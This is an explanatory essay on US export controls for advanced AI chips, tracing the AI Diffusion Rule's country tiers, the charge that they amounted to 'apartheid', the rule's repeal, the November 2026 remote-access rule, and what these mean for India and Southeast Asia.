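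The ranking might also have failed because countries found a way round it. Harithas thought that Tier 2 states might build a "Third Way" together, and doubted that they would simply defect to China. They would design cheaper, more specialised chips rather than try to match Nvidia, perhaps using RISC-V, a standard that anyone can use, and run openly published models on them. China publishes many of those models, so the United States could lose influence even if no government sided with China. *An Open Door*, from CSIS, the think tank where Harithas worked, likewise warned that controls aimed at China could push developing countries towards it.

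In early 2025 China was far from being able to supply India with AI chips. It could not make enough for its own companies. Huawei's best AI chip could perform at most 400 trillion operations a second, compared with 2,250 trillion for Nvidia's best. Of 263 AI models whose hardware was known, only two had used Huawei's chips.

The Takshashila Institution's *Should the US Sell Advanced GPUs to China?* (2026) recommended that India secure its computing power through a US-led partnership while using American, Chinese and Indian models side by side. Chinese open models suit this approach because they do not need Chinese chips. But the rule had been gone for almost a year when the paper appeared, so the case for hedging evidently did not depend on it.

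### What is left of the charge

The word "apartheid" is wrong if taken literally. South Africa's government classified its own people by race, whereas BIS classified companies by location and headquarters and restricted what others could sell them. It did not sort individuals, and its middle tier included India, Poland, Switzerland and Brazil. A government also owes more to the people it rules than to foreign customers.

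In *Rationed Intelligence* (Völkerrechtsblog, 2026), Shivam Kumar, a law student at the University of Allahabad, grants that the controls may serve legitimate security interests. But Kumar raises a serious objection, that one state sorted all the others without their consent and gave them no explanation or means of appeal. Kumar compares this to the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The rule is worse on consent, because countries could refuse to join the treaty, while no Tier 2 government had agreed to its tier.

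One could answer that a seller may choose its customers, but this is less convincing because BIS's controls also reach foreign-made chips, so an Indian company that could not buy from Nvidia could not easily turn to a non-American manufacturer either. In principle, India could have complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO). A WTO panel has ruled, in a case about Russia, that states are not the sole judges of their security exceptions. But no panel has applied this to AI chips, and the WTO's appeals body has stopped working.

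Harithas argued that telling a country "you were never going to win anyway" is different from telling it "you are not allowed to try". This holds even if Shah was right that India had little use for more chips. Harithas meant it as a warning about resentment, but it is also a fair moral distinction. The Oxford census shows that most countries were far behind for commercial reasons, and a legal limit on catching up needs a justification that market forces do not. BIS cited the danger of weapons and cyberattacks, but did not explain why that danger was greater in Portugal than in Spain, or in India than in Italy.

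Kumar wants published criteria, a say for the countries affected and some procedure for review, but admits that this system would still sort countries and that the strongest states would do most to shape it. Kumar offers a modest precedent, the Wassenaar Arrangement, which in 1996 replaced CoCom, the Western bloc's Cold War system of export controls, brought in more states and published its control lists. But Wassenaar works by consensus, and Russia has in effect blocked new controls on advanced chips since 2022, which is one reason Washington went ahead without the group.

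## From the rule's withdrawal to the controls of November 2026

On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, BIS announced that it would rescind the AI Diffusion Rule and would not enforce it in the meantime. BIS gave two reasons, quoted in the Takshashila Institution's analysis of the repeal: the rule would have burdened American companies and stifled innovation, and it would have damaged US relations with dozens of countries "by downgrading them to second-tier status". Within four months of issuing the rule, BIS had accepted its critics' point that the tiers ranked countries, but it treated this as a diplomatic problem for the United States rather than a wrong done to others.

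### Who wanted the rule gone

American companies had also objected to the rule. Nvidia said it was dressed up as an "anti-China" measure but would harm US competitiveness without improving security. Oracle wanted Washington to "flood the zone" with American products, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (2025). The Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), the chip makers' trade body, told BIS in April 2025 that the rule set up "a country-by-country quota system" for mainstream products. SIA (2025) called BIS's claim that most AI technology would escape the controls "simply incorrect", because they also covered older chips, and both consumer and data-centre products.

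These companies were defending their sales rather than fairness between nations, but their interests matched those of the capped countries, since Nvidia stood to gain from every chip India bought. This makes it hard to see the tiers as a joint effort by the American government and American business to hold poorer countries back.

The May announcement left the rule in the regulations. BIS declined to enforce it but did not publish a formal rescission until November 2026, eighteen months later. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), it was unclear during that time which parts still applied, because some had written earlier BIS guidance into law.

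India's Takshashila Institution welcomed the repeal as good for the country's strategic autonomy (its freedom to act without depending on any one power). Because Indian companies could now buy all the chips they needed, the institution suggested that the government reconsider its own chip purchases and turn to other priorities. It also cited the analyst Pranay Kotasthane's argument that the rule had broken a basic principle of policy design, that each instrument should have one target. BIS had used a single set of controls to protect security, keep the American lead in AI, help US exporters and win diplomatic concessions.

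The welcome was cautious because BIS had issued guidance with the withdrawal, warning companies inside and outside the United States that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips could bring criminal penalties. BIS said the chips had been produced in breach of US export controls. An Indian company could now buy American chips without a cap, but buying the main Chinese alternative carried a legal risk. Members of Congress had also proposed a Chip Security Act, which would require advanced chips to report their location. The Takshashila Institution thought this would undermine the autonomy even of countries on good terms with Washington.

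India's technology minister had recently spoken of developing Indian AI processors by 2029. According to the same analysis, this was a possible response to American attempts at control, but rapid success was highly unlikely because India relies heavily on foreign software and machinery to make chips.

### Bargaining or better tiers

BIS promised to replace the rule but did not settle what the replacement would be. In the same week, President Trump toured the Gulf and announced large AI projects with Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, two countries that had needed licences for advanced chips since 2023. Under this approach, a country's access would depend on what its government could negotiate rather than on its tier.

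A few days earlier, the Carnegie Endowment had warned against relying on such deals. It accepted that chips gave Washington useful leverage. The United States could, for example, press India to lower trade barriers, switch from Russian to American oil and gas, and crack down on chip smuggling. But the Biden administration had needed months to help broker one deal between Microsoft and the Emirati company G42, and it never reached the broader agreement it wanted with the Emirati government. Officials handling dozens of negotiations at once might trade valuable technology for minor concessions, such as extra purchases of American soybeans. Or they might fall behind on licences and halt American chip exports by accident.

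Two other options seemed no better. Restricting sales to every country, allies included, would shut American companies out of foreign markets and might lead Japan and the Netherlands to stop cooperating on controls against China. Dropping the controls outside the arms-embargoed countries would let smuggling continue and move a strategic industry to states with different interests. The Carnegie Endowment therefore preferred tiers, with these changes:

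- The top group would take in the whole European Union, along with Israel, Switzerland and Iceland.
- Countries in the middle group would have a clear route to promotion.
- India would get a higher cap, and could raise it further through an agreement with Washington.
- Trusted cloud companies would no longer face the 7% limit on their computing power in any one country.
- The allowance for small orders would fall from about 1,700 H100s per company to about 300, then double each year for three years.

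The route to promotion was partly meant to counter the impression that US policy was "designed to permanently exclude the Global South". But the rest of the plan would have made the country groupings look more colonial. Portugal and Poland would have moved up, while India would have stayed in the middle group with a bigger allocation. Companies in countries too poor to negotiate would have lost most of their licence-free allowance, at least at first.

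Bargaining weakens the charge that the hierarchy is fixed, because a country's position depends on its latest deal. But it does not make access more equal, because the Gulf states had money and energy to offer and most African governments have much less. Under a published cap, a small country at least knows what it can buy without having to offer anything in return for access.

### From chips to models

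In February 2026, India hosted an international AI summit in New Delhi, where the capped countries could put their own case. The summit's declaration gave diplomatic backing to extending access beyond a few countries to compute, the processing capacity used to train and run AI. It did not bind BIS or give any country a right to buy chips.

In June 2026 the US government restricted the use of American models over the internet, which BIS had left unrestricted in 2025. A directive prompted by a security concern barred all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two models made by the American company Anthropic. The models then went offline worldwide, and access later returned.

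The directive resembled apartheid more closely than the tiers did in one way, because it sorted people by nationality, while the tiers had sorted companies. But it fitted the charge less well in other ways. It separated Americans from everyone else, with no privileged allies and no line between North and South, so British and Japanese citizens lost access along with Indians. The interruption was also temporary, whereas the charge is about a lasting division.

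In India the episode revived the argument about "tech denial" and home-grown AI, with good reason. Indian policy had concentrated on obtaining chips, but chips don't protect a business whose software depends on a model in California that can be switched off. Training a comparable model in India would be slow and expensive. Using published models is cheaper, and nobody can withdraw a copy that already runs on an Indian machine, but those models may be weaker.

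In 2025 the Takshashila Institution wrote that if governments took more control of AI development, the world could split into two tiers, one with the most capable systems and the other with much weaker open-source models. The June directive briefly created that division and put India's wealthiest competitors in the lower tier alongside India.

### The November 2026 rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule as part of a new rule about Chinese companies. BIS released *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) on 16 November, and the rule took effect three days later.

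Chinese companies could not import the best American chips, but they could rent them in other countries. BIS had said in 2009 and again in 2014 that providing computing power over the cloud was not subject to export controls, as the law firm Wiley Rein explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Data centres in Southeast Asia made a business of renting them these chips. One Singapore company, Megaspeed, bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips and built data centres across the region, according to Garekar (2026) in *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports*. Authorities in Singapore and the United States are investigating the company.

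The first part of the rule applies to data centres everywhere, including India. Exporters now need a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre if they know it will provide a large amount of computing power to companies that are based in Macau or an arms-embargoed country such as China, or whose ultimate parent is based there. The threshold is 12 million TPP, or about 760 H100s. This is less than half of what one company could have bought each year without a licence under the old rule. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence. BIS exempted online shops' and social media companies' recommendation systems, which it considers less dangerous.

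The second part matters more for the charge of hierarchy. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, which BIS says present "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". Companies headquartered in the United States and their subsidiaries are exempt when they build in these countries, provided the exports are reported to the US government. The rule also restores the older licence requirements for several other groups of countries, including parts of the Middle East and Central Asia. Those countries lost the 2025 exception for small orders as a result of the repeal.

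*US targets China's remote access to AI chips* (2026), from the Indian news agency IANS, lists the five, and India is not among them. The table shows how the change affects a company that wants to buy several thousand H100s.

| Company and location of its data centre | AI Diffusion Rule | November 2026 rule |
|---|---|---|
| Indian company in India | Approval needed, with a limit | No licence for the destination |
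| Portuguese company in Portugal | Approval needed, with a limit | No licence for the destination |
| Malaysian company in Malaysia | Approval needed, with a limit | Licence needed |
| Japanese company in Malaysia | Approval needed, with a limit | Licence needed |
| US company in Malaysia | Approval needed, with a limit | Exempt, with reports to the US government |

All five countries had been in Tier 2, but its European members, such as Portugal, Poland and Switzerland, now face no licence requirement of this kind. The countries under the new restrictions therefore look more like the critics' "Global South" than Tier 2 did. But BIS has a better explanation for this list than it had for the tiers. Hindustan Times' *US curbs open up to scrutiny key pathway Chinese AI labs use* (2026) reported American think-tank researcher Ryan Fedasiuk's view that the four Asian countries were listed because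 they had served as transshipment networks. His explanation did not cover Brazil.

The exemption for American companies is harder to defend on security grounds alone. Garekar expected it to create a "two-tier operating environment" in Singapore, with strict licensing for local and other non-American operators and an exemption for Amazon, Microsoft and Google. BIS might answer that it can supervise American companies more easily. Still, a Singaporean company with a clean record now needs permission to buy chips that an American competitor in Singapore can buy without it. Under the 2025 rule, companies from all the allied countries could apply for the most favourable status abroad, but in the five countries only American companies now have that privilege.

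Singapore's government said it was studying the rule and looking for ways to secure "trusted access" for its companies. *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’* (Ang, 2026) reports that the government described the country as a trusted business hub that did not condone firms using their links with Singapore to evade other countries' laws. In Washington, John Moolenaar, chairman of the House committee on China, welcomed the rule for closing loopholes that China had exploited for years (Select Committee on the CCP, *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting*, 2026).

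Other Americans questioned how the government had made the rule. BIS's announcement said that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written it. *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reported that a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, had never seen that happen with a BIS rule. Morrison Foerster described some of the rule's statements about the legality of earlier data-centre deals as "contestable".

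The timing was also political. According to The Straits Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026), President Trump was leaving for a meeting with Xi Jinping, and the Commerce Department was under pressure after reports that it had ignored chip smuggling.

The five countries had no formal say in advance. BIS issued the measure as an interim final rule, which let it skip the usual public comment before the rule took effect (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). It is accepting comments until 19 January 2027, two months after that date. The objection that one state sorts the others without asking them therefore applies to this rule as much as to the Diffusion Rule's tiers.

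By 26 November, sellers of Nvidia chips were already warning "neoclouds" (smaller cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) not to rent capacity to Chinese customers, according to Hindustan Times' *Nvidia chip sellers warn neoclouds against renting AI computing capacity* (2026).

### India's position in December 2026

India has better access to American chips than it would have had under the AI Diffusion Rule. No country cap applies, and an Indian company can order chips for its own data centre without a licence for the destination. But if the company wants to rent a large amount of its computing capacity to a Chinese company, its suppliers need permission from Washington. BIS has also removed model weights from its control list, so the 2025 obstacle to sending advanced closed models to India no longer exists. That probably makes little practical difference, because companies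 seldom hand over the weights of their best models.

The November rule also favours India in chip design. BIS presumes that any advanced logic chip a factory makes is a controlled AI chip unless there is an accepted way to show otherwise. The new rule leaves designers in countries that need a licence for AI chips, such as Brazil and Malaysia, with fewer ways to rebut that presumption. India is not in that group, which should help if its planned AI processors are ever made in a foreign factory.

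But Morrison Foerster notes that BIS kept one important part of the 2025 rule, its claim to authority over foreign-made chips bound for any country. A future restriction on India could therefore cover foreign-made chips too.

The Secretary of Commerce could impose such a restriction without a new system of tiers, by adding any country to the list of five after consulting either the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser. BIS has also said it may downgrade the export-control status of countries that tolerate evasion, or restrict imports from them. In May 2025 the Carnegie Endowment expected controls on Southeast Asia to push smuggling elsewhere, "perhaps to India, elsewhere in Asia, or Latin America", and Brazil is now on the list.
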